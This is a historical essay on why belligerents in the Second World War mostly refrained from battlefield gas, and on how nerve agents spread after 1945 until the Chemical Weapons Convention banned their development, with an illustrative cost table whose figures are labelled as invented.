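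The invasion of Kyushu was due on 1 November. To be fully ready to use gas by then, the chiefs would probably have had to give gas weapons priority in shipping before the end of July. They also needed to settle the question before 6 July, when President Truman was leaving to meet the other Allied leaders at Potsdam. On 19 June they approved more production but no shipping priority, so the weapons would travel in whatever space was free. Marshall, at least, thought deploying the extra weapons would amount to a decision to use them.

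The next day Leahy replied sharply to Marshall that Roosevelt had publicly ruled out first use. No replies from the heads of the navy and the air forces survive. The chiefs did not seriously debate the matter again before Truman left for Potsdam, and apparently nobody asked him to decide. An army briefing paper for the conference recorded only that the chiefs had discussed a change of policy "informally".

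This was a real opportunity to use gas, with weapons, a target, senior supporters and a date. The chiefs let the deadline pass without formally rejecting gas, while other ways of ending the war went ahead. On 16 July the first atomic test succeeded. Bernstein thinks Truman might well have yielded to pressure for gas if the war had lasted into the winter.

Officials were still nervous about anything that resembled gas. In June the army recommended spraying a chemical to strip leaves from vegetation in the Pacific. The government refused because the chemical's name sounded too much like cyanide.

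### False alarms and accidents

Germany may have come closest to using gas because of a mistake. In October 1943 British bombers started a firestorm in Kassel that killed more than 5,000 people. About 70 per cent of them suffocated, many from carbon monoxide, and their bodies turned such vivid colours that the authorities at first thought the RAF had dropped poison gas. According to the account that SIPRI quotes, they took steps towards retaliation before German doctors found the true cause through post-mortems.

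The account gives no details of the "steps", so it is unclear how dangerous this was. Officials might have ordered bombers to load gas, or they might only have asked for a list of targets. SIPRI also relies on a single source. But the mistake was easy to make, and a government that had promised instant retaliation would have had little time to investigate.

The mustard gas mines that burned German soldiers at Jasło in September 1939 had posed a similar problem. Ochsner flew to the scene with two colleagues, and chemical analysis confirmed that in this case the gas was real. They reasoned that the Polish high command would gain nothing from using gas at one bridge and would disgrace itself, so the order had probably been local. Headquarters waited anxiously for more reports, but none came. Germany used the incident for propaganda, claiming that Britain had supplied the mines, but did not retaliate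 with gas.

Other alarms ended in a similar way. In December 1939 German newspapers claimed that British cruisers had shelled the warship *Admiral Graf Spee* with mustard gas, until a Uruguayan medical commission examined the wounded and found no sign of it. A German shell reportedly hit an Allied gas dump at the Anzio beachhead in Italy and sent a cloud drifting towards the German lines. The Allied commander reportedly warned his German opponent that the release was an accident. SIPRI dates this to early 1943, a year before the Anzio landing, which is a reason to treat the story with some caution.

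### Contested reports of small-scale use

In May 1942 German military authorities reportedly admitted, without giving details, that their forces had used gas by mistake once in Poland and once in the Crimea. A newspaper correspondent had reported mustard gas bombs on the suburbs of Warsaw on 3 September 1939, and the Polish government in exile made the same accusation. SIPRI's account does not independently confirm the accusation.

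The Crimean reports are more serious. After the German victory near Kerch in May 1942, thousands of Soviet soldiers and civilians took refuge in the Adzhimushkay stone quarries, where some held out until the end of October. According to a Soviet account, the Germans sealed the exits and repeatedly forced in large quantities of poison gas, and searchers later found more than 3,000 bodies in five mass graves. Ochsner wrote that gas would have been useful in the caves at Kerch but that orders specifically prohibited it, while survivors testified that the Germans used it.

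Ochsner had an obvious reason to deny an atrocity by the army he had served. The number of bodies does not show whether gas was used, since people in the quarries also died of thirst, hunger and shelling. Pilecki Institute's *Zgłoszenie przeciwko Oberkommando der Wehrmacht (OKW) ws. zabójstwa ponad 63 000 ludzi* is a file from a 1966 West German preliminary investigation into a complaint that the German high command had gassed over 63,000 people at Kerch, nearly five times the roughly 13,000 who are thought to have sheltered in the quarries.

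German troops probably used some kind of gas or smoke in the quarries, but the type of gas and the source of the orders remain uncertain. The supposed German admission of a mistake fits poorly with repeated attacks on sealed tunnels. It may refer to something else, such as the chemical mortar bombs that the Soviet news agency TASS had reported on 7 May, before the siege began.

In the Pacific, Japanese soldiers sometimes used irritant smoke against American troops, and on Guadalcanal in January 1943 they threw grenades filled with hydrogen cyanide. These were small, desperate attacks that junior officers or individual soldiers made without Tokyo's approval, and the United States did not retaliate.

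The United States did not retaliate for Japan's much larger gas attacks in China either, although Roosevelt had threatened to. The historian Richard Overy, reviewing Dorsey's book in EuropeNow (*Holding Their Breath*, 2024), agrees with Dorsey that the Allies needed solid proof that an enemy had adopted gas as an approved tactic, and says they lacked it in China. Bernstein likewise thinks Roosevelt was right to blame local commanders. But SIPRI reports that Japan's Army General Staff had decided to use gas in China, and that two American officers inspected gas casualties near Hengyang in June 1944. The demand for proof was sensible, but it also gave a president who hated gas a reason not to carry out his threat.

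### Precautions against starting a gas war by mistake

Governments tried to avoid giving their enemies an excuse to use gas. Germany kept its gas weapons at home, even though this could have delayed its retaliation considerably. In the summer of 1944 Japan withdrew its stocks from forward areas so that no reckless field commander could provoke American retaliation. Japan was reportedly prepared to overlook small Allied gas attacks to avoid a general gas war. Early in the German invasion, the Red Army would not let its chemical units make even ordinary smokescreens, in case the Germans claimed the smoke was gas.

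Churchill at first wanted to avoid publicity about gas. In January 1941 he told the Chiefs of Staff that newspapers and the BBC should not make a fuss about protection against it, because Germany would present this as proof that Britain was about to attack. His fear was reasonable, as Germany responded to his May 1942 threat of retaliation by accusing him of planning to start a gas war and inventing a German threat to cover it.

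White phosphorus, which armies used to make smoke and start fires, was a particular worry because it also burns people. In 1942 German commentators hinted that British phosphorus bombs would justify a reply with gas. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the British chiefs warned that Eisenhower's plans to use phosphorus might breach the Geneva Protocol and provoke Germany. Eisenhower refused to change the plans, and the Germans did not respond with gas.

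The United States relied mainly on central control. A 1934 standing order had allowed American forces to use gas from the start of any war. Marshall cancelled it in April 1942 and required the War Department's approval. From that December, only the president could authorise gas, even in retaliation. Marshall's 1945 proposals therefore needed Truman's consent, which Marshall apparently never sought.

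## Why was gas not used on the battlefield?

Each time gas was nearly used, a particular person, shortage or deadline got in the way. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald describe a near-consensus among scholars on three broader causes: the two sides threatened each other with retaliation, governments and the public found gas abhorrent, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. Scholars disagree about how much each cause contributed. The stockpiles helped to keep gas off the battlefield if fear of retaliation was decisive, but they added danger and did little good if armies had simply never wanted gas.

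### Threats of retaliation

The best-known explanation is that the threat of retaliation deterred both sides. The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon examined the war from this angle in *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (1984). Hitler was one of the leaders who made such threats, telling the German parliament on 1 September 1939 that anyone who fought with poison gas would be fought with it.

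Churchill's threat of May 1942 was more specific. The Soviet government had told him that Germany might use gas on the eastern front. He announced that Britain would treat a gas attack there as an attack on itself and carry gas warfare "far and wide against military objectives in Germany". Britain repeated the warning in April 1943.

Roosevelt warned Japan in June 1942 that if it went on using gas against China or any other ally, the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure". A year later he extended the warning to all the Axis powers and said the United States would strike munitions centres, seaports and other military objectives throughout the attacker's territory. In the same statement he promised that the United States would never use gas first. The promise made the threat more useful, because an enemy that expected to be gassed anyway would have had little reason not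 to use gas itself.

Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, reports that the British Chiefs of Staff feared Churchill's pledge might lead to gas warfare at once, and that many of them objected that Britain could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas. Churchill's promise to protect the Soviet Union had therefore given it some power to start a gas war.

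The best evidence that deterrence worked comes from Germany after it lost control of the air. Some Germans suggested using gas against Soviet partisans hiding in tunnels and bunkers. General Ochsner thought this would have succeeded, but he wrote that it would also have given Germany's enemies an excuse to use gas on every front, and perhaps on German cities, when Germany could no longer retaliate. SIPRI reports that 25 million Germans still had no gas mask in 1945. The army was also vulnerable because it relied increasingly on horses and lacked the rubber to make enough masks for them. Göring reportedly told his captors that this was a strong reason not to start a gas war.

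The choice of victims is also consistent with fear of retaliation. Italy and Japan used gas on a large scale only against Ethiopia and China, which could not reply in kind, and Japan largely refrained from using it against the Americans, who had gas of their own.

Deterrence is a much weaker explanation for the first half of the war. Until about mid-1943, Germany was better placed than Britain to attack cities with gas, and Allied stocks were small at first. If fear of retaliation had been the main restraint, Germany should have been most tempted in those years. Yet it did not use gas in its campaigns in Poland, France or the Soviet Union.

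Price and Tannenwald also question why leaders should have feared gas more than incendiary bombs, which were already destroying cities. In 1944, the British planners who would have organised the retaliation thought gas would do less damage to Germany than the bombs Britain was already dropping. The Germans may therefore have feared British gas more than the planners thought it warranted.

### A weapon that armies did not want

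The way Germany fought more easily explains why it did not use gas in its early campaigns. Its attacks depended on surprise and speed, and gas would have reduced both. Units would have had to coordinate each gas attack with their neighbours, and then cross or avoid the ground they had contaminated. Gas weapons and protective equipment would have taken space in supply columns that were already stretched. If the enemy had replied with mustard gas, the advance could have stopped. Gas also needed central control, whereas the German army left many decisions to commanders on the spot. Ochsner wrote that in Russia gas could only have slowed the army down.

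Conditions elsewhere were often unfavourable too. In the North African desert, gas attacks by day would have needed far more weapons because of the strong sunshine, and all supplies had to come by vulnerable sea routes. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that many of Germany's latest agents were not in a deliverable form when the war began, and that early victories and growing shortages of raw materials then reduced German interest in gas.

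These practical objections apply mainly to an advancing army, which gas would slow down. A defender may want that delay. Poland and France probably had too little gas or could not have deployed it in time, and using it would have gassed their own civilians. But Germany in 1944 had a large stock and a coast to defend. Supply problems would have made a long gas war difficult, but they do not fully explain why Germany did not try gas on the beaches.

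Frederic Brown, an American historian whose 1968 study supplied much of SIPRI's evidence on the United States, thought fear of retaliation mattered less than a deeper cause, which was that armed forces had never accepted gas as a normal weapon. He wrote that gas was "too technologically demanding and psychologically disquieting" for the military profession. The later history of gas gives this some support. Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, points out that machine guns, tanks, aircraft and submarines all became standard weapons after the First World War. Gas appeared in only a few of the roughly 200 wars fought between 1918 and 1990.

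Legro's 1994 article attributes the non-use of gas to military culture, an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. British army officers remembered gas as a weapon that had brought civilian chemists into their work and complicated the battlefield. Their regiments resembled social clubs and looked down on technical specialists. The Director of Artillery was responsible for gas, but his gunners seemed to care more about their horses. The Royal Air Force might have been more open to gas, but it preferred to spend its money on explosives and incendiaries. In 1942 Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding wrote in a draft article that Britain should drop mustard gas on Germany, and the Chiefs of Staff made him remove the passage.

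Legro supports his argument by comparing gas with two other kinds of warfare that governments had condemned between the wars, the bombing of civilians and submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning. Britain and Germany entered the war intending to respect all three limits, but accidents soon tested them. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, despite clear orders to spare such ships. The submarine's captain came from a service that trained its men to attack trade aggressively. When German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, Britain, whose air force believed in strategic bombing, responded by attacking Berlin.

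Germany and Britain both declined to act on reports that gas had been used. In the summer of 1941 the German command received five reports that Soviet forces had used chemical weapons, and twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The command decided there was too little objective evidence, conceded that one gas bomb might have fallen, and did nothing. Britain ignored reports of Japanese gas in China in 1942, partly because it feared for India. In 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the Chiefs of Staff still would not accept the evidence.

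Legro sorts the accidents into seven cases and finds that military culture correctly predicts the outcome in all seven. The usual view that armies push for escalation correctly predicts only three. The result is impressive, but seven cases are few, and Legro both proposed the theory and judged what each service believed. In the gas cases, culture is also hard to separate from fear of retaliation, because an army that fears retaliation has as much reason to overlook twelve wounded men as an army that dislikes gas.

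Military habits could also change quickly. In 1940 British officers who had neglected gas for years planned to spray it on their own beaches, and in 1945 General Marshall was willing to use it on Japanese soldiers. Edward Spiers, whom Schmidt quotes, considers lack of preparation a principal reason that the major powers did not use gas, but Schmidt disagrees. Schmidt's view fits 1940, when Britain was willing to use gas despite having very little, while Spiers's fits 1945 better, because a shortage of weapons in the Pacific made it easier for the American chiefs to put off a decision.

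### The taboo, and leaders who disliked gas

The political scientist Richard Price argues that armies neglected gas partly because people had come to see it as illegitimate. Cruelty alone does not explain this taboo, since American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers while some of their leaders considered gas improper for the same task.

Price and Tannenwald trace the taboo partly to chance. In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague to ban shells that spread asphyxiating gas, largely because no such weapon existed and the promise seemed unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas services, especially in Britain and the United States, exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks to win tariffs and save their departments. The campaign frightened the public and helped revive the demand for a ban. Price and Tannenwald argue that without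 this history, gas might well have become an ordinary weapon.

Governments connected the taboo with the conduct of "civilised" nations, which made it easier to excuse the use of gas against people they considered uncivilised. Italy defended itself by claiming that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Ethiopia also could not retaliate, so the case cannot show whether that or its exclusion from the taboo's protection mattered more in making it a target.

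Price and Tannenwald look for wars in which one side could have used gas without facing gas attacks in return, but did not. Their examples include the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the American war against Japan. The last is weaker than they suggest, because American planners still feared Japanese retaliation.

Some leaders had strong personal feelings about gas. Roosevelt hated it, and American planners assumed until his death that he would reject any proposal to use it first. The US Army's historians comment that the generals would have argued with him if they had seriously disagreed. Hitler had been injured by mustard gas in October 1918, and German officers assumed that he would not start a gas war. His regime murdered prisoners with gas, so any reluctance he had is hard to call a moral objection. Churchill had no such aversion, and his advisers held Britain back from using gas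 in 1944.

*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of enlisted American troops in Hawaii, in which 24 per cent favoured using gas against Japan first and another 67 per cent favoured it only in retaliation. These figures suggest that a rule against using gas first was fairly widespread, but that very few men objected to gas as such. Men who had been exposed to tear gas in training were less willing to support using gas.

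The strength of the taboo against gas today is a poor guide to its strength in the 1940s. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) notes that the war's outcome reinforced the taboo. At a US Senate hearing in 1990, a speaker argued that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it in battle, although nobody present knew why he had not. Modern opposition may also be weaker than it looks. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* argues that some people privately support using such weapons but are afraid to say so.

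### Why "no gas" was an easy rule to recognise

A taboo alone does not seem enough to explain why gas was not used, since merchant ships and cities were attacked despite taboos against it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who cannot negotiate during a war can still settle on a limit, but only one that both can recognise without discussion. "No gas" is such a limit. A rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and each side would have had to guess the other's answers.

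Following the limits on submarines and bombers required constant judgement. A submarine captain had to decide whether a distant ship was a warship or a liner, and a bomber crew had to find a military target and hit nothing else. Honest mistakes were frequent, and each one made the rule harder to believe in. The limit on gas required no such distinctions, which may explain part of the contrast that Legro attributes to military culture.

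Some modern evidence suggests that people judge weapons by type as well as by the harm they do. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026), a survey experiment with American respondents, varied the weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the effectiveness of a strike. Casualties mattered most, but respondents still preferred conventional weapons to chemical ones when the other details were the same.

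In practice the line was less clear than Schelling's argument implies. White phosphorus, smoke and irritants all lay close to it, and Japan crossed it in small attacks against the Americans. The rule survived because governments decided not to count such cases as breaches. The Geneva Protocol and the declarations of 1939 also helped governments find the line by marking it out before the fighting began. Schelling's argument therefore explains how enemies could keep to a limit they already wanted, but not why they wanted it.

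### What the law contributed

The Protocol's ban on use seems to have had little direct influence on wartime decisions. SIPRI thinks the ban might have decided the matter when the arguments for and against gas were nearly equal, but that such cases must have been rare. Britain had reaffirmed its promise to obey the Protocol only months before its generals planned to break it. The United States was not a party, and the 1940 edition of its army manual on the laws of war stressed that no treaty barred the country from using gas.

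SIPRI finds that law mattered mainly because it slowed the acceptance of gas as a standard weapon, which left armies less prepared to use it and leaders less willing to authorise it. According to a post-war German account cited by Price, the legal ban was part of the reason gas received low priority when Germany allocated resources. The State Department had held since 1927 that the United States was morally obliged not to use gas first, even without a treaty.

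Public promises had a similar effect on the governments that made them. Anyone in London or Washington who wanted to start a gas war first had to persuade a leader to break his word. Roosevelt's 1943 pledge was still an obstacle in 1945, and breaking it would have conflicted with American hopes of moral leadership after the war.

The law's contribution is hard to isolate, because the public dislike of gas that discouraged generals had also helped produce the treaty. But if SIPRI is right, a ban on use did have some effect on development.

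### A simple test for first use

A short calculation helps to show how these causes interacted. A government that thinks only of advantage should use gas first if:

gain > own costs + (believed chance of retaliation × loss from retaliation)

The gain is how much more gas would achieve than the best alternative, such as high explosive. "Own costs" are those that arise even if the enemy never retaliates, including shipping, delay, harm to friendly civilians and damage to the country's reputation. The numbers in the table are invented. They use an arbitrary scale and roughly follow SIPRI's description of each case.

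| Case (all figures invented) | Gain | Own costs | Believed chance of retaliation | Loss from retaliation | Total expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1940, with German troops ashore | 60 | 15 | 0.7 | 50 | 50 | Pays by 10 |
| Germany, June 1944 | 50 | 20 | 0.9 | 100 | 110 | Fails by 60 |
| United States, summer 1945 | 25 | 20 | 0.4 | 30 | 32 | Fails by 7 |

For Britain in 1940, the total expected cost is 15 + (0.7 × 50) = 50. The gain is large because the country's survival might have depended on holding the beaches, and the costs are low because the targets were close to British airfields. Retaliation was likely, but it would have carried political risks for Germany.

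Germany's possible gain in 1944 was also large, but Allied bombers could have reached almost any German city. With these figures, using gas would have made sense only if Hitler had put the chance of retaliation below 30 per cent, which would have been strange after two years of public warnings.

The American case is much closer and depends on whose estimate of the gain is used. The US Chemical Warfare Committee calculated that unrestricted gas warfare would force Japan to surrender within three months, but the army's Operations Division did not think gas would be so decisive. Gas bombs would also have taken casings from the incendiary programme, which had caused 93,000 casualties in Tokyo in a single raid in March 1945. If the estimated gain rises from 25 to 45, first use has a net benefit. It also has a net benefit, of 2 points, if the Americans' estimate of the chance of retaliation falls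 from 0.4 to 0.1, which might have happened if they had known how weak Japan's gas forces were.

The figures illustrate SIPRI's account but cannot confirm it, because they were chosen to fit it. The test also treats a government as one person with one set of aims, but Churchill and his planners disagreed about what using gas would gain, and Marshall and Admiral Leahy disagreed about whether gas was acceptable at all. The test also works badly for a leader who expects to lose everything. By early 1945 Hitler might have cared little about the destruction of German cities, so the prospect of retaliation might no longer have restrained him.

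Norms and habits are harder to include in the test. If they are counted as an extra disadvantage of using gas, the test can explain any decision after the fact by making that disadvantage large enough. They also affected the other factors in the test. American commanders in the Pacific had been unwilling to allocate shipping to gas, so by 1945 preparing a gas attack would have taken a large effort. Most importantly, habit helped determine whether anyone did the calculation, since officers with no interest in gas did not look for situations where it would be worth using.

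SIPRI judged that fear of retaliation was strong, but that in most of the war "there was little for it to constrain". SIPRI allows two possible exceptions, Germany during the Normandy landings and the United States at the end of the Pacific war. Early in the war, dislike of gas and its practical drawbacks seem to have been enough to prevent its use. Fear of retaliation became important later, once Germany had both a large stock of gas and a strong reason to use it.

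### Did the freedom to develop gas help?

The Geneva Protocol let states build the gas weapons they would need to retaliate, which probably helped deter gas attacks in 1944. Without gas, Churchill and Roosevelt could not have credibly threatened to reply in kind, and the Allies were already bombing German cities so heavily that they had few other punishments left to threaten.

But the same freedom to develop gas had given Germany the weapons that the Allies had to deter it from using. A ban on preparing for gas warfare would have removed the need for this deterrent if every country had obeyed it, but if Germany alone had broken it, the Allies would have had no gas to retaliate with. This was a real possibility, because Germany had evaded the Versailles ban at Tomka in the Soviet Union and later kept tabun secret from the Allies for more than eight years.

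For the first years of the war, countries mostly developed gas weapons freely without using them on the battlefield. The Allies did not yet have enough gas to frighten Germany very much, and Germany had little need to use its own. SIPRI judges that stocks were probably too small to do significant damage until the last two years. Governments were still deterred because they overestimated what the enemy had, so much smaller stockpiles might have deterred just as well. Production continued partly through momentum, and at least half a million tons of chemical weapons, counting shells and bombs, were almost entirely unused when the war ended.

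Developing gas weapons also put restraint at risk. Each country's preparations looked like plans to attack to its enemies, who responded by preparing more. Tabun gave German advocates of gas a reason to hope for decisive success. In the United States, the build-up for retaliation became an argument for using gas first.

The freedom to develop gas probably strengthened restraint in 1944, when Germany had the most to gain from using gas. It was not the main reason for restraint during most of the war, and throughout it increased the damage that a single failure of restraint could have done. Whether a ban on development would have been safer depends on whether other countries could have detected a violation in time, and nobody had found a way to do that before 1939.

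Restraint in the war also rested on conditions that had little to do with the size of the stockpiles:

- In most situations gas offered little that other weapons could not do. The main exceptions were landings on defended coasts and attacks on troops in caves.
- Governments with a reason to use gas believed that the enemy, or an ally of the enemy, was able and willing to reply. They also believed that the enemy would hold back if they did.
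- A large gas attack would have been hard to hide, and its victims would usually have known who was responsible.
- Both sides recognised the same line. They had enough time and self-control to treat doubtful incidents as accidents.
- Only a few people could authorise gas, and many of their military advisers disliked it or thought it was a distraction.
- No leader was confident enough in a secret new gas to gamble on winning before the enemy could recover and respond.
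- In Germany, the leaders with least to lose did not win the generals' support.

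## What happened to nerve agents after 1945, and how was their development banned?

When Germany surrendered, most of its tabun was still in unused bombs and shells. The Allies, who had learned of nerve agents only a few weeks earlier, now held thousands of tons of them, along with German documents and several of the chemists who had developed the agents. Within about fifteen years, both sides in the Cold War were making their own nerve agents.

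### What the victors took

The Soviet Union got the factory at Dyhernfurth, and its engineers moved equipment from there to Stalingrad. Soviet officers reportedly recovered Richard Kuhn's papers on soman from a mine where the Germans had hidden them. The British and Americans questioned Otto Ambros and Gerhard Schrader, who later went back to working on insecticides. The Nuremberg court sentenced Ambros to eight years for his part in using slave labour at Auschwitz, but he was free by 1951 and went on to advise chemical companies. Other German chemists moved to Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland.

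Ambros had warned Hitler that other countries could copy tabun "very shortly". The United States did not begin large-scale production of sarin until 1953, and the Soviet Union did not until about 1959. Neither had a wartime reason to hurry, but both had German results to start from. If the Allies had learned of tabun from a German attack, Germany's monopoly might have lasted longer than Ambros had suggested.

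The next discovery came in 1952, when Ranajit Ghosh, a chemist at the British company ICI, found a new group of related compounds while looking for insecticides. ICI put one on sale in 1954 but soon withdrew it because it was too poisonous. By then Porton Down, the British government's chemical warfare laboratory, was studying the group as weapons. The resulting V-agents are more toxic than sarin and evaporate slowly, so they can make ground dangerous for days. Tabun had similarly passed from insecticide research to the German army fifteen years earlier.

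Britain gave up its plans for an offensive arsenal in 1956 but shared the V-agents with the United States, which produced one of them, VX, during the 1960s. The Soviet Union made a close relative of VX. Russia eventually declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent. About four-fifths of this was nerve agent, roughly two and a half times the amount of tabun Germany had made.

### Bombs on the sea floor

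Britain sank most of the German nerve agent weapons it had captured. In 1946 its forces scuttled ships carrying about 3,000 tons of them in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, according to a minister's answer to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1994). Norwegian and Swedish surveys in the early 1990s found no trace of nerve agent there.

Britain kept a larger batch of tabun bombs for almost ten years, and many leaked. STV News' *Operation Sandcastle* reports that in 1954 the Ministry of Defence decided the bombs had no value now that nuclear weapons and sarin existed. In 1955 and 1956 the British loaded about 17,000 tons of them into three old merchant ships and sank the ships in the Atlantic, 80 miles north-west of Northern Ireland. The Independent, a British newspaper, reports 71,000 quarter-ton bombs, which closely matches the official weight.

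These figures include the bomb casings. If agent made up about a third of the weight, as SIPRI assumed for British weapons, the three ships carried more than two-fifths of all the tabun Germany had produced.

In 1960 a member of Parliament asked whether anyone had dumped nerve gas near Britain. Christopher Soames, the war minister, described the dumped cargo in Hansard (1960) as "captured German gas bombs". His son Nicholas, by then a defence minister, named nerve agents in his answers in the 1990s. The government never monitored the Atlantic dump site, arguing in Hansard (1995) that the water was too deep and that sea water makes tabun harmless.

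That argument is reasonable for tabun but much weaker for mustard gas, which can survive in lumps on the seabed and has burned fishermen in the Baltic. Mustard gas and phosgene made up most of the 120,000 tonnes of weapons that Britain dumped between 1945 and 1949, a figure from another answer in Hansard (1995). SIPRI's higher total of 175,000 tons probably includes weapons that the British dumped from German ports. The US Navy also sank shiploads of old chemical weapons between 1964 and 1970, and stopped after a congressman made the practice public.

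Some of the war's gas weapons are still on land in China, where the Japanese army left them. *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that Japan has missed its deadlines for destroying them.

### Tests after the war

Porton Down began testing the German agents soon after the war. The Imperial War Museums' catalogue entry for the film *Nerve Agent Trials at Porton Down* lists eight trials between 1948 and 1951, at least two of them apparently with tabun. British scientists also ran field trials in Nigeria to see how nerve agents behaved in a tropical climate. The Independent reports that historians still do not know who did the dangerous work of filling shells by hand, or whether the trials harmed people living nearby.

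The laboratory exposed more than 3,400 people to nerve agents between 1945 and 1989, most of them servicemen. Many later said they had thought they were helping research into the common cold. In one series in 1953, scientists put liquid sarin on men's arms to estimate the dose that would kill a man through his skin or clothing. In late April one volunteer fell into a coma but recovered. The scientists reduced the dose and continued. On 6 May they gave the lower dose to Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, who collapsed and died within hours.

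A coroner held the inquest into Maddison's death in secret and recorded a verdict of misadventure. In 2004 the jury at a second inquest found that the state had killed him unlawfully. The US Army tested some 250 chemicals, including nerve agents, on about 7,000 soldiers at Edgewood between 1955 and 1975.

### Iraq, Aum Shinrikyo and Syria

Iraq was the first country known to have used a nerve agent in battle, during its war with Iran. United Nations investigators identified tabun in 1984, and Iraq later used sarin. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *The History of Chemical Warfare* describes the Iraqi campaign as the most extensive use of chemical weapons since the First World War. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas and killed thousands of civilians.

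Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, but Iran and the Kurds, like Ethiopia and China in the 1930s, had no comparable ability to retaliate with chemical weapons.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo planned to make 80 tonnes of sarin to help bring about the end of the world. Its chemists made good sarin in a laboratory, but they lacked the engineering skill to run a larger plant and never got their factory working. Germany, with far greater resources, had also failed to get from a pilot plant to a sarin factory. The sect still killed eight people in the town of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo underground in March 1995.

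In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Syrian government forces used sarin again in 2017 against civilians in Khan Shaykhun.

### How much of this would have happened anyway?

Chemists outside Germany were also looking for insecticides, and Bernard Saunders had made a weaker relative of the nerve agents in wartime Britain. In the early 1950s, Ghosh in Britain, a defence chemist in Sweden and Schrader all found compounds of the V-agent type. Even without the German weapons programme, some army would probably have had a nerve agent by the end of the 1950s. This estimate is uncertain because the discoveries were not fully independent, as Allied investigators had circulated Schrader's wartime results to industry after 1945, which helped others know where to look.

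Insecticides from the same chemical family have killed far more people than nerve agents, mostly through suicides and accidents in poorer countries. Nearly all of those deaths would have happened without any military work.

The wartime programme is clearly responsible for the deaths and injuries at Dyhernfurth and for some 20,000 tons of nerve agent weapons on the seabed. It also gave the Cold War arsenals a head start of perhaps five to ten years, which was partly responsible for Maddison's death. Without the German work, Porton Down would probably have had no sarin to test in 1953, although Porton Down might have harmed someone else with another agent later.

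Iraq's nerve agent programme was less closely connected to Germany's wartime work. Iraq chose tabun and sarin, both German discoveries, but its programme operated under the name of a state pesticide company and bought equipment from foreign suppliers, some of them West German. By the 1980s, a government could have found a nerve agent in the open literature and bought much of the production equipment on the open market, regardless of what Germany had done in 1942.

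### A ban that covered development

Governments began negotiating a ban on chemical weapons in 1968 and opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature in January 1993. It came into force on 29 April 1997. Its members may not develop, produce, store or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) points out that the treaty allows no reservations. Members therefore give up even the right to retaliate in kind, which the Geneva Protocol had left intact.

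The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, an approach taken from the British draft of 1933. A poison is a weapon if someone intends it for a purpose the treaty does not permit. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against gas. This definition deals with the long-standing problem that chemists keep discovering new poisons, because the ban covers a new agent with no peaceful use as soon as it is discovered.

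Research on protection remains lawful, as it was under the Versailles ban. The Convention makes this exemption harder to abuse by requiring states to declare the work and limiting each to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals.

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. This was meant to avoid the blanket inspection that the League's experts had thought necessary in 1932. The first list contains warfare agents and chemicals with almost no use except in weapons, and has the strictest controls. The third contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. Companies report what they make and handle above set amounts, and inspectors visit some of the plants, usually more than 200 civilian sites a year. Some plants that make unlisted chemicals must also report.

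If a member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection, which the accused state cannot refuse. SIPRI called this a safety net in case the routine system failed. In the treaty's first quarter-century, no state asked for one, partly because accusing another state and finding nothing would have been embarrassing.

The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Destruction of the declared Cold War stockpiles finished in July 2023, according to *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW* (Arias, 2024), by Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general at the time. Eight countries had declared a total of just over 72,000 tonnes of agent. The original deadline was 2007, with extensions allowed until 2012, so the work finished eleven years after the last permitted date. It was still an enormous achievement,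 because the destroyed agent weighed roughly as much as all the agent Germany made in the Second World War, and a much larger share of it was nerve agent.

### Why it took almost seventy years

Negotiators banned germ weapons first, in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibited their development but had no system of inspection. This was easier than banning chemical weapons because many governments thought germ weapons had little military value, while chemical weapons were a proven part of both sides' Cold War arsenals. As late as the 1980s, NATO rejected a zone free of chemical weapons in Europe because it would have weakened the alliance's ability to retaliate.

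By 1984 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty, based on an American proposal. Iraq's gas attacks then made the talks more urgent, and relations between Washington and Moscow improved. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections at short notice. SIPRI gives particular weight to the US-Soviet talks of 1986 to 1991, in which the two governments exchanged detailed figures on their stockpiles and promised to destroy the weapons under verification. The United States also stopped producing a new generation of chemical weapons, which it had begun making in 1987.

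In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up using gas, even in retaliation, once the Chemical Weapons Convention was in force. American forces had just fought Iraq, which had gas, and had other ways to threaten the country. Nuclear weapons and accurate conventional bombs had largely replaced gas as a deterrent.

The chemical industry had changed its position too. Companies had once feared that inspectors would spy on them, but by the late 1980s many were helping to design and test the inspections, to protect both their trade secrets and their reputation.

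Verification methods were therefore only part of the explanation. Apart from better instruments, the checks on factories required no invention that was out of reach in the 1930s. It mattered more that the two largest owners of chemical weapons had come to think they could do without them. The Convention is good evidence that states can ban the development of a weapon they no longer value much, but weaker evidence that they will ban one they still want.

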